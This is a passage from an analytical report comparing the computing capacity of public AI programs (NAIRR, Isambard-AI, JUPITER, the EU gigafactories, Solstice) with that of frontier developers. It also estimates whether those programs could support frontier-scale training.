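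Most of that total is no longer available. Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, accounted for 87.5 percent of it and was due to retire in October 2024. Even before then, NAIRR projects had only a small part of each machine's time. CSET estimated that AI projects were allocated 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming the chips ran at full speed. That equals about 900,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, less than the 1.4 million that a single applicant could request under Britain's open access call. CSET judged that the whole allocation could have trained a model like GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4.

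A newer estimate is possible from the list of machines in Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, a presentation from January 2026. The federally supported machines with H100-class chips were:

- Vista, at the Texas Advanced Computing Center: 608
- DeltaAI, in Illinois: 456
- Expanse AI, in San Diego: 136
- Bridges-2, in Pittsburgh: 80
- Anvil AI, at Purdue University: 80

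These add up to 1,360. The list also has about 900 A100s (an older Nvidia chip with roughly a third of the H100's speed) and more than a thousand slower chips. They bring the total to around 1,800 H100-equivalents, excluding a few specialised AI chips that are hard to convert.

These machines are in different states, too far apart to share a training run. Vista alone would need 66 years to train Grok 4. Even if all of them could work as one machine, they would provide about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP a year, and training Grok 4 would take 22 years. NSF also allocates some of the machines through ACCESS, its general program for scientific computing, so NAIRR users have to share them.

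Private partners add more compute, but the amount is hard to estimate. NSF lists $24 million of time on Nvidia's cloud service and $20 million of credits for Microsoft's. At $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, the two would buy 15 to 29 million GPU-hours, or 4 to 8 percent of Grok 4's training run. That is probably too high, since cloud companies usually charge credits at list prices, and Dahan and colleagues show Nvidia's contribution as paused by January 2026. NSF also announced that the cloud company Voltage Park would donate one million H100 hours, to be shared among projects across the country. That total is smaller than the largest award one British applicant could seek.

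The American program provides the least computing power of the three, even though most of the world's frontier developers are in the United States. A team that won every federally supported chip in NAIRR for a year would have about a third of Isambard-AI's capacity.

### Who has the rest of the world's AI compute

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Isambard-AI, JUPITER and the US machines on the January list together equal about 31,000 H100s, or 0.16 percent of that total. Zenith and the smaller European machines would raise that share, but it would still be small.

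Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Both percentages are approximate because the count misses some chips and compares different chips by their advertised 8-bit speed. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) links the concentration of computing in industry to who makes the models, noting that Epoch AI identified no notable AI model from academia in 2024.

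Chip ownership is a poor guide to who can train a frontier model, because the owners rent out much of what they have. Anthropic and OpenAI own almost none of the chips they use. The five frontier developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's working supply at the end of 2025. The rest went to cloud customers, smaller model developers and systems such as those that choose advertisements. A newcomer could rent chips too, but it lacks the money. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of GPU-hours had risen about 30 percent that year, probably because Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much.

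Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. That is about 320 times the size of Isambard-AI. Epoch AI based the estimate on the 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity that OpenAI disclosed, working out how many chips of each type that would run. Electricity also determined the size of Isambard-AI. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues recall that Bristol first proposed 3,000 chips. The government then asked for as many as the site's 5-megawatt supply could support, which was 5,448. OpenAI's disclosed capacity was 380 times that supply.

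The largest known AI data center is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX's AI division. It has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At 40 percent utilisation, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about ten days, or do a full year of Isambard-AI's work in 32 hours. In practice, both would take somewhat longer, because spreading one run over so many chips would lower utilisation.

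Spending shows the same gap without the need to convert between chips. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues put the full cost of Isambard-AI, including electricity and staff for five or six years, at over £300 million, about what Anthropic spent every four days that quarter.

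Part of Anthropic's compute spending goes to serving customers, which a research machine doesn't have to do. Epoch AI divides Anthropic's 2025 compute spending into $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for running models. If the same split held in 2026, Anthropic's spending on research and training would match the lifetime cost of Isambard-AI about every six days.

A single contract can also be far larger than a national program. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, the older site in Memphis, and part of Colossus 2. JUPITER, by comparison, cost €500 million. A government that wanted to put one new developer on equal terms would have to spend many times what it now spends on all users of its public machines.

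### The experiments before the final run

The comparison so far has covered only final training runs, which overstates how close the public machines come to supporting frontier development. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that final training runs for released models, such as GPT-4.5, accounted for about a tenth of it. The rest went on testing ideas at different scales, generating artificial training data, basic research and training models that OpenAI never released.

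That estimate covered one company in one year. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish their accounts when they sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, which let Denain and Wu test the estimate. They compared each company's spending on research compute with the estimated cost of training the models it released slightly later.

| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
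|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares have wide margins of error. MiniMax's depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training might have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. The shares also measure spending rather than computation. The final run's share of the FLOP is probably higher than its share of spending, because chips sit idle more during experiments, while researchers fix errors or wait for results. Spending is still the better measure for judging public programs, because they grant GPU-hours, and an idle hour uses up as much of an allocation as a busy one.

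A developer doing a run the size of Grok 4 would need about 77 Isambard-AI years in total at OpenAI's ratio, or about 33 at MiniMax's. These figures reflect the research budget of a company that does runs of this size, and some of that research would also help with its next model. But a newcomer also has to do research to find out which mixture of data works, why training becomes unstable and which ideas stop working at larger scales.

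Public allocations are particularly awkward for the experiments that precede a final training run. A developer can describe the final run in an application, with a number of chips and an end date, but experiments are harder to plan because the results of one determine what to try next. A team with its own cluster can start another test right away, while a team on a shared machine may have to save its remaining hours for the final run or apply again.

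### Can cheap training close the gap?

The best objection to these calculations is that the leaders spend far more than they need to. Denain and Wu explain why a follower might spend less. If most of the cost of a frontier model is finding out what works, a competitor can learn this from published papers, rumours or the model's own outputs and pay mainly for the final run. The competitor also saves time just by knowing that something is possible.

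DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training its V3 model took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s. Isambard-AI, running at full capacity, provides that many GPU-hours in about three weeks. Two awards of the maximum size in Britain's open access call would provide the same amount.

The figure is believable. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb for training compute, that comes to

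6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek's training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, which required about 33 percent of the H800's peak 16-bit speed. That is within the normal range, and DeepSeek did much of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic. It saved compute mainly by using a small part of a very large model for each token. A skilled team could use the same method on Isambard-AI, because it doesn't require a private machine.

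But the 2.8 million hours cover only the final run and, according to DeepSeek's report, exclude earlier research and tests of model designs, methods and data. If the final run was between 10 and 23 percent of the total, as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the whole effort would have taken 12 to 29 million GPU-hours, or between a quarter and three-fifths of a year of Isambard-AI's time. The GPU-hour figure also leaves out salaries, the cost of collecting data and whatever DeepSeek learned from other companies' models. The whole effort might still fit on a public machine, but only if one company got a very large share of the machine's time.

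DeepSeek-V3 is also two years old. Few developers publish GPU-hours, so the filings from MiniMax and Z.ai are the best evidence of what low-cost developers have spent since. At $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, the final training runs for the models each company released over about a year would have taken 9 to 21 million GPU-hours. Isambard-AI could complete either company's runs in less than half a year. MiniMax's total research compute was equivalent to one to two Isambard-AIs running for a year, and Z.ai's was equivalent to one and a half to three.

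The comparison with MiniMax is the most favourable one for public compute. A country that gave one company all of Isambard-AI could roughly match the computing budget of MiniMax, which later sold shares to the public. JUPITER has enough chips to support two companies of that size, and perhaps four. A public machine could therefore plausibly provide the computing a team needs to reach the point where private investors would pay for the next stage.

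The example of MiniMax and Z.ai is weaker evidence that low-cost training leads to the frontier. Denain and Wu treat both Chinese companies as followers and looked for signs that followers can skip experiments by copying, in which case they should devote a larger share of their spending to final runs. MiniMax did, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. With only three companies and wide margins of error, Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion. Copying is also limited as a route to the frontier, because a follower can only learn what the leaders have already done.

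Companies behind the frontier also struggle to earn enough to pay for their next model. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together have about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

A developer that wants to stay the same distance behind the leaders has to increase its compute as fast as they do, unless its methods improve faster than theirs. At fivefold growth a year, DeepSeek-V3's 2.8 million GPU-hours would become about 70 million on the same chips after two years. That would take all of Isambard-AI almost a year and a half, or all of JUPITER four months. With experiments at MiniMax's ratio, the developer would need all of JUPITER for about a year and a half, and the leaders would have advanced further by then.

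## Whether planned public machines will reach frontier scale

Some planned public machines would have about ten times the computing power of JUPITER, currently the largest European machine. Frontier developers are also expanding, so the gap will close only if public capacity grows faster than theirs.

Epoch AI has measured both rates of growth. It built a database of about 500 AI supercomputers from public sources such as company announcements and news reports. The database records each machine's owner, chips, power supply and opening date, and how certain the entry is. When an owner had disclosed only the power supply, the researchers used it to estimate computing power. The entry for Colossus 2, for example, assumes a mix of two Nvidia chips because its owner hadn't disclosed the mix.

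By this count, the private sector's share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. The total computing power of public clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, while that of private clusters grew by a factor of 2.7. If both rates continued, the private share would reach about 97 percent by 2030. The private share may be higher than the database shows, since companies keep some clusters secret.

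### Britain's twentyfold target

Britain has set the clearest numerical target. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), a plan from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, commits more than £1 billion to expanding AIRR from 21 AI exaflops in 2025 to 420 in 2030. Over five years, that means growth of

20^(1/5) ≈ 1.8 times a year.

Public clusters had already been growing at this rate since 2019. The plan would keep Britain on that trend, which private clusters have outpaced for years.

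Frontier training has grown faster still. If the compute used in the largest runs kept rising fivefold a year, it would grow about 3,000-fold (5^5) between 2025 and 2030. British public capacity would grow 20-fold, so its size relative to a frontier run would shrink by a factor of about 150. DSIT expected demand for compute at the frontier to rise 10,000-fold by the end of the decade, which would shrink Britain's relative capacity further.

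Fivefold annual growth in training compute seems unlikely to last until 2030. Starting from Grok 4 in July 2025, it would lead to a training run of about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP in 2030. Finishing that run in 100 days at 40 percent utilisation would take around 460 million H100-equivalents, 23 times as many as chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

Money would probably slow the trend first. In the evidence published with the roadmap, DSIT (2025) reports that the cost of training AI models has multiplied by 2.6 each year since 2016, while chip performance has improved by only 31 percent a year. At that rate, the successor to a run that cost $500 million to $1.1 billion in 2025 would cost $60 billion to $130 billion in 2030. Electricity is another limit, because the largest sites already need more than a gigawatt and new power plants and grid connections take years. Developers also need a growing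 share of their chips to serve customers. McKinsey forecast for DSIT that running models would account for 57 to 71 percent of British compute demand in 2035, up from 16 percent in 2023.

Slower growth in frontier training compute would help Britain less than one might expect. The table assumes that the government meets its target and gives the whole expanded resource to one training run.

| Yearly growth of the largest training run | Growth over five years | Fall in Britain's relative size | Time for all of AIRR to do the largest run of 2030 |
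|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3,125 times | 156-fold | More than 1,100 years |
| 2.7 times, like private clusters | 143 times | 7-fold | More than 50 years |
| 1.8 times, like AIRR | 20 times | None | 7 years |

Even in the last row, Britain would only be as far behind in 2030 as it was when Isambard-AI opened.

The target may also be easier to meet than it looks, because it is set in AI exaflops, which can be counted at different levels of numerical precision. Isambard-AI's 21 exaflops are measured in 8-bit arithmetic. Newer Nvidia chips also work in 4-bit arithmetic, and if the government counted their 4-bit speed, it could reach 420 exaflops with about half the ordinary training speed of a true twentyfold expansion.

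### Two British machines at £750 million each

Britain is paying for two large new machines that are easy to confuse because each has a budget of £750 million. *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (Blackman, 2026), for example, places the machine from the government's AI hardware plan in Edinburgh. *A decisive shift to power British AI*, the UK government's June 2026 announcement of that plan, promises a new AI supercomputer and, "in addition", a national supercomputing service at the University of Edinburgh.

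The Edinburgh machine is mainly for high-precision modelling and simulation, such as climate research, and is not part of AIRR. It is further along than the other project. EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, reports in *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) that builders had completed the frame of the machine's building by September. The search for a supplier began at the end of July, and EPCC expects to announce the winner in early 2027 (EPCC, 2026). The roadmap planned to bring the machine online in 2027, but EPCC now expects the service to begin in the first quarter of 2028. The machine will have 24 megawatts of power, nearly five times as much as Isambard-AI, and its graphics chips could also train AI models. But a long training run would displace the simulations for which the government is buying it.

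The other machine will join AIRR. It had no host in July, when DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) invited research organisations to offer a site. DSIT wants a first phase using up to 10 megawatts running by early 2028, and the full system, using 20 to 30 megawatts, in the 2029/30 financial year. DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) sets aside £400 million of the budget for specialised chips, largely for inference (running models after training). EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026) reports that the first contracts went to Fractile, Olix and Lumai in December.

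That leaves £350 million for both the data centre and more conventional chips. So the part of the new machine best suited to training will have a budget not much larger than Isambard-AI's lifetime cost, although it will buy faster chips.

The machine's 30-megawatt power supply gives another rough estimate of its size. At the efficiency of OpenAI's data centres in late 2025, it would run about 27,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of the roughly 109,000 that a twentyfold expansion implies. Chips in 2030 will do more computation per watt. DSIT also plans to buy commercial cloud time for AIRR, which would help many users but wouldn't add chips to the machine.

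This is consistent with the roadmap, which says public machines will be "only a small share" of Britain's computing capacity. It forecasts that the country will need at least 6 gigawatts of AI-capable data centres by 2030. The new AIRR machine would use half a percent of that power.

### The EU's gigafactories

The EU's plans are much larger. On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC JU invited bids to build up to seven AI gigafactories. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*, the EU and national governments will provide up to €10 billion and expect at least €20 billion of private investment to follow. The call is divided into two lots.

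| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum chips per site, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips per site, second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site, first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| Further EU money, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Participating countries | Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain |
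| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

The original deadline for both lots was 12 November. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that Lot 1 got extra time so that governments could finish their budget procedures and commit their money. EuroHPC JU had planned to choose the winners in early 2027, and each site should open within 18 months of signing its contract. A consortium that signed in mid-2027 would open its first phase by the end of 2028. EuroHPC JU says most of the public money will come from the next EU budget, which starts in 2028.

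Unlike the AI factories, the gigafactories will belong largely to industry. A consortium of companies, investors and public bodies builds and runs each site. The EU and the participating countries promise to buy computing time, which makes it easier for the consortium to raise private money. The consortium can sell the remaining time to others.

The law behind the scheme limits how much of each site the public will control. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026) allows the EU to pay up to 17 percent of the capital cost of a site's computing infrastructure, or to buy computing time of the same value in advance. One or more national governments must at least match that, and each payer gets computing time in proportion to its contribution. If the EU and one government each paid 17 percent, they would together control about a third of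 the site. Public money is also a third of the overall budget.

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025), a September 2025 draft of this law, said that the best AI factories would have up to 25,000 advanced chips and were "only capable of developing middle-range AI models". The final text of January 2026 omits the chip count and says the factories are capable of developing "mainly middle-range AI models". This wording allows for an occasional larger model, but the law still gives this limit as the reason Europe needs bigger sites.

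According to the regulation, the next generation of frontier models is expected to need at least three to four times as many chips as the largest AI factories have. In the first phase of the call, a Lot 1 site could open with only 25,000 chips, the number that the draft associated with middle-range models. Those chips would be newer and faster than JUPITER's, but the site would not reach the regulation's threshold until its second phase.

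The threshold is also based on the size of European public machines, while frontier scale keeps growing. At their minimum sizes, the seven sites would together have 220,000 chips in the first phase and 600,000 in the second. Epoch AI listed 550,000 for the planned Colossus 2 alone. It also listed a privately led campus in France, planned for 2028, that would have about 500,000 chips and serve Mistral, the country's best-known model developer. If it is completed, the campus would have five times as many chips as the minimum for the largest gigafactories.

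### The US Energy Department's machines

The best evidence that a public machine can approach frontier size comes from the US Department of Energy. In October 2025 the department announced a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle to build two AI supercomputers, Solstice and Equinox, at Argonne National Laboratory. These machines are separate from NAIRR. Solstice will have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Equinox will have 10,000, according to Argonne's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*.

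Equinox will arrive before Solstice, the machine that matters for frontier training. NVIDIA (2025) expected Equinox to be available in the first half of 2026, while Argonne said only that it would arrive that year. ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* noted that Solstice had no delivery date.

HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* reports that Solstice and Equinox would together deliver up to 2,200 exaflops of AI performance, but cautions that this figure needs interpretation. It works out to 20 petaflops per chip, about eight times a Blackwell chip's ordinary 16-bit speed. For 16-bit training, Solstice would match about 250,000 H100s, or ten JUPITER supercomputers.

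The next table compares the planned sites. It assumes 40 percent utilisation, one developer with sole use of the site, and gigafactory chips as fast as Solstice's. Bidders may well buy faster chips, which would shorten the times. The last column uses the projected size of the largest run in December 2026, based on the fivefold trend.

| Site | Chips | H100-equivalents | Time to repeat Grok 4 | Time for a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP |
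|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER (today) | 24,000 | 24,000 | 20 months | 17 years |
| Gigafactory, Lot 1, first phase | 25,000 | 62,500 | 8 months | 6 years |
| Gigafactory, Lot 2, first phase | 40,000 | 100,000 | 5 months | 4 years |
| Gigafactory, Lot 1, second phase | 75,000 | 187,500 | 11 weeks | 2 years |
| Gigafactory, Lot 2, second phase | 100,000 | 250,000 | 2 months | 19 months |
| Solstice | 100,000 | 250,000 | 2 months | 19 months |

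Solstice could repeat the largest known training run of 2025 in about two months, which no public machine so far has come close to doing. Public computing could therefore reach frontier scale. A government can order 100,000 chips, as a company can, if it is willing to pay for them or to share the machine with companies that will.

Public machines have difficulty reaching frontier scale because the frontier keeps growing while they are being built. Suppose Solstice had been ready in December 2026 and had spent seven and a half months, the best run length if frontier compute grows fivefold a year, training a single model. That model would have used about 14 percent of the compute of the largest run at the time it finished, the same share as a JUPITER run started in July 2025. Solstice would be ten times larger than JUPITER, but on that trend the frontier grows tenfold in less than a year and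 a half, and each year of delay cuts Solstice's relative size by another factor of five.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, has announced plans for two more machines at Los Alamos (NNSA, 2026). Called Mission and Vision, they will use Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin platform.

Much of this computing is meant to serve the Genesis Mission, a federal program begun in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the goal as building "the world's most powerful scientific platform". Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, put the cost of the launch at $5 billion, about half of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The funding is also contentious among scientists.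 Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, writes that Darío Gil, who leads the program, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to it.

Genesis is designed for many users. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in its first year, all chosen by the department. Argonne National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission* (2026) describes a three-day event in October at which the award-winning teams got technical help and computing resources to connect their work to the platform. Argonne says its new machines are for the department's researchers. A start-up can't simply apply for time on Solstice to train a general-purpose chatbot, whereas a British start-up can apply for time on Isambard-AI.

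The government could use Solstice to train its own frontier model, which would be close to what some supporters of public AI want. NVIDIA says that the machine will support the department's "mission of developing AI capabilities", which is broad enough to include this. But the government would have to choose to set aside hundreds of other projects for months, and the awards so far suggest that it will not.

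### How much one developer could use

A site's total size sets an upper limit on what one developer could train there. The developer's actual compute also depends on how much of the site is public, how much of the public part goes to that developer, and for how long.

A full-size Lot 2 gigafactory would have 100,000 chips. If the EU and one national government each paid 17 percent of its cost, the public would control the equivalent of 34,000 chips. If they gave a quarter of this to one developer for six months, which would be far more generous than existing programs, the developer would have 8,500 chips, equal to about 21,000 H100s, and could do about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP of training. That is roughly a quarter of Grok 4's training run and less than 3 percent of what the frontier would have reached by December 2026 on the fivefold trend, and a site of this size won't exist for several years.

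Even that would mean overriding other users' claims to time on the machine. A Council of the European Union regulation requires the EU to reserve some of its time on the machine for EU-funded research, and to give free access to public bodies and to small companies' innovation projects. The regulation also allows the EU to give free time to projects building open frontier models, chosen through a competition, and governments can add some of their own time. Consortia may spread a gigafactory over several sites if at least one meets the minimum scale and fast links connect them, but training one model across distant buildings is harder than training it in one.

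Competition for public computing time is already intense in Britain. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications for a total of over 67 million GPU-hours within three months. Isambard-AI can supply at most about 48 million a year across all its users. The average request was roughly 330,000 hours, a thousandth of what Grok 4's training would have taken on the same chips. Some applicants said they were building frontier models, but Sovereign AI would have to refuse nearly everyone else for years to give one of them enough time for a frontier run.

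Larger machines will give each project a little more compute, though governments tend to add users as they add chips. If the Energy Department divided Solstice equally among its 297 Genesis projects, each would get about 340 chips. With those, a project could train a model with 10^25 FLOP in a year, about three times the compute of DeepSeek-V3's final run. That would be a big improvement for a university laboratory, and a team could use the model to show investors what it can do. But the run would still use only one-fiftieth of the compute of Grok 4's.

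A well-funded newcomer that wants to rent chips in Europe might do better as a paying customer of a gigafactory, since the consortium can sell about two-thirds of the computing time commercially. Renting 25,000 chips there for six months would provide more than half the compute used to train Grok 4. At $1.50 to $3.00 per H100-equivalent hour, this would cost between $400 million and $800 million, which the newcomer would still have to raise.

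## Who gets computing time from the US National AI Research Resource

NAIRR pools time on federally funded computers with resources that companies and nonprofits contribute, and researchers apply for access. It has no large computer of its own. By September 2026, NSF counted more than 25 private-sector partners.

The partners' gifts vary widely. On NSF's list of pledges, EleutherAI, a nonprofit group that trains open models, offers 100,000 GPU-hours toward a large model for scientific research. Anthropic offers ten climate researchers the use of its Claude model, and OpenAI offers up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety and the social effects of AI. Another partner gives 20,000 students access to online programming notebooks. A NAIRR award can therefore be time on chips, a software license, or permission to send questions to a finished model, and the last two can't be used to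 train a large model.

### From application to allocation

According to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, researchers and educators at US universities, nonprofits and government bodies can apply, as can "startups and small businesses with federal grants". The owners of individual machines may add their own restrictions.

Suppose a university group wants to train a model that finds tumours in medical scans but has never used a large machine. It can begin with a NAIRR Start-Up project, a trial allocation whose name has nothing to do with start-up companies. The group fills in an online form and gets an answer within two weeks. It then has up to three months on one machine to test its code and measure how long training takes.

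The group uses those measurements to write a full request of at most three pages, explaining the scientific goal, the amount of computing, the help it needs and its team's experience. At least two reviewers read the request in a roughly monthly cycle. Lauren Michael and Timothy Middelkoop, who coach applicants, list the usual reasons for rejection in their September 2025 slides, *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*. They say many applicants fail to connect the hours they want to the experiments they plan, and others can't show that they have worked at a similar scale before. Such experience is hard for newcomers to show, since few people get it without a large machine.

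If the reviewers approve a proposal, a committee looks for a suitable machine. The committee includes a representative from every organization that supplies resources, including the companies. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the private partners. The committee can reduce the request or move the project to a machine with more available capacity. Applicants hear the result within three months and then wait another one to three weeks for access.

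According to Dahan and colleagues, the group also has to use its time within 12 months and make the products of its research openly available. It has to find its own money for salaries, because NAIRR supplies resources but not research funding.

### How large the awards are

NAIRR's official guidance sets no upper limit on requests, so the practical limit is the free capacity on the machines. The table lists some awards and sample requests that NAIRR's trainers use.

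| Example | What the user gets | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Sample course for 150 students | 20 hours each for a final project | 3,000 |
| David Baker's group, University of Washington | 5,000 hours on the Lonestar machine in Texas | Up to about 20,000 |
| Nvidia cloud grant, minimum size | Four eight-chip nodes for a month | About 23,000 |
| Sample research request | About 200 training runs | 50,000 |
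| Horizon, large awards | Six months on a new machine in Texas | 250,000 to 1 million |

Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, and NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* includes his computing award. The figure of 20,000 assumes each of his hours covers a node with four chips. NVIDIA describes its grants as lasting at least a month, so some were larger than the minimum.

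Michael and Middelkoop rate the request for 50,000 GPU-hours as excellent. The applicants had timed one training run and multiplied by the number of runs. They planned about 200 runs of about 250 GPU-hours each. Training Grok 4 on H100-class chips would take 7,000 times as many GPU-hours as the whole award.

A rough calculation suggests that this is near the top of what an ordinary project can expect. The federally supported machines that NAIRR listed in January 2026 have about the computing power of 1,800 H100s, which could supply at most 16 million H100-hours a year. NAIRR has taken on about 300 projects a year. If it had exclusive use of the machines, which it doesn't, an even split would give each project about 53,000 hours.

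The exception is Horizon, which belongs to a new NSF-funded facility run by the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) and was not on the January list. TACC's *Horizon User Guide* (2026) gives 17 November 2026 as the opening date for early users and lists 4,000 Blackwell chips, equal to about 10,000 H100s. That makes Horizon more than five times as powerful as all the machines on the January list combined and nearly twice as powerful as Isambard-AI.

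NAIRR may not get most of Horizon's time. TACC's *LCCF Allocations* describes a separate competition for scientists who need very large computations. Its only rule about NAIRR bars an investigator from holding Horizon time through both programs. But even a quarter of Horizon would more than double the federal computing power behind NAIRR. With that quarter and full use of its older machines, NAIRR would have about 4,300 H100-equivalents, roughly four-fifths as many as Isambard-AI alone.

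### Could a start-up train its own model?

A start-up with a federal grant can apply, and NAIRR's priorities include creating open-source models, so one that wanted to train a small open model would have a plausible case. A company with only private investors would be ruled ineligible before anyone read its proposal, although Dahan and colleagues note that "other types of organizations, such as commercial entities, may be eligible".

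Because of the requirement to share results, a start-up that plans to sell access to a secret model would have to give away its main asset. The requirement matters little to developers that release their models anyway and earn money from hosting or customised versions. A released model could also help a team attract investors, since anyone could test it.

Horizon offers the best chance of training something substantial. TACC accepts applications from US companies, especially small ones with strong research skills, provided that they publish their results. The largest award is 500,000 units, each worth an hour on two Blackwell chips. At 40 percent utilisation that comes to

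10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is slightly more computing than DeepSeek used for the final training run of its V3 model in 2024. A team could finish such a run in ten and a half days if TACC gave it all 4,000 chips at once. The amount is surprisingly large for an American public program and exceeds the maximum award in Britain's open access call.

Few start-ups are likely to get the maximum award on Horizon, which is less than 1 percent of the compute that Grok 4 needed. Applicants need current research funding that has passed peer review, and TACC expects typical requests to be much smaller than the maximum. The highest-ranked proposals get close to what they asked for, while lower-ranked ones get much less. A start-up that won the maximum and spent it all on a final training run would have no compute left for the experiments that come before that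 run, and it could not apply for a second Horizon project at the same time.

Nearly all NAIRR users therefore get research access. Through Horizon, NAIRR could also help a handful of teams, most of them academic, train models below the frontier. It doesn't enable teams to enter frontier AI development, and its rules don't suggest that NSF designed it to do so.

The projects that NSF publicises fit this description. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* features a model that identifies farm pests from photographs, software that plans radiation treatment for cervical cancer, and a virtual world in which AI systems try to untie knots. It also includes a tool for looking inside large language models, but no general-purpose model meant to compete with those of the big companies. NSF now wants NAIRR's next phase to create "practical pathways" for start-ups and small businesses. That could mean looser eligibility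 rules, but a company would still need far more computing to build such a model than the program has given anyone so far.

### More good projects than computing time

From the start, the program could not meet demand. It gave its first awards to 35 projects in 2024. Sethuraman Panchanathan, then NSF's director, said at the time that reviewers had rated 50 projects positively but that NAIRR lacked the resources to support them all, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*.

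A NAIRR Pilot presentation after the first year listed more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects, or about 1.7 requests for every approval. This ratio is an imperfect measure of the shortage. Reviewers turn down some proposals because they are weak, and some were probably still waiting for a decision. The ratio also leaves out some unmet demand, since the committee can approve a project but cut its hours, and researchers who expect to be refused may never apply.

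Only about 80 percent of partners' contributions were in use at that point, even though hundreds of requests remained unapproved. This suggests that only some resources were scarce, most likely fast chips, and that some of the software and services were in less demand.

The number of projects roughly doubled in a year. NSF reported over 400 research teams in September 2025, and a year later the total had passed 800 projects. Bruch's figure of about 900 includes educators as well as research teams. The amount of computing may have grown much less, because the small Start-Up awards were new in 2025 and each adds a project to the total.

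### How much comes from the companies

The AI Now Institute warned in 2021 that a national research cloud would depend on the large technology companies. The pledges that NSF lists with a dollar value total about $57 million. Nvidia pledged $30 million of this, Microsoft $20 million and OpenAI up to $1.25 million, so roughly 90 percent came from companies that build frontier models or sell the chips and cloud services used for them. NSF lists no dollar value for the contributions of Amazon, Google, Anthropic and Meta.

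Nvidia and Microsoft account for a smaller share of the actual computing than of the pledges, because the pledges leave out the federal machines. At market prices, the two companies' cloud credits would buy 15 to 29 million GPU-hours. If NAIRR users had half the time on the federal machines since the pilot began, they would have received about 21 million GPU-hours from them. The two companies would then have supplied roughly two-fifths to three-fifths of the total. This estimate is probably too high because the credits are valued at list prices.

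The companies' share has probably fallen since. By September 2025, Nvidia, Amazon and Google had paused their cloud contributions, and the pause was still in place in January 2026. Horizon will further increase the share of government hardware, though Nvidia made its chips. The pause also shows a weakness of relying on donations, since donors can stop at any time and researchers who planned to use their machines then have to look elsewhere.

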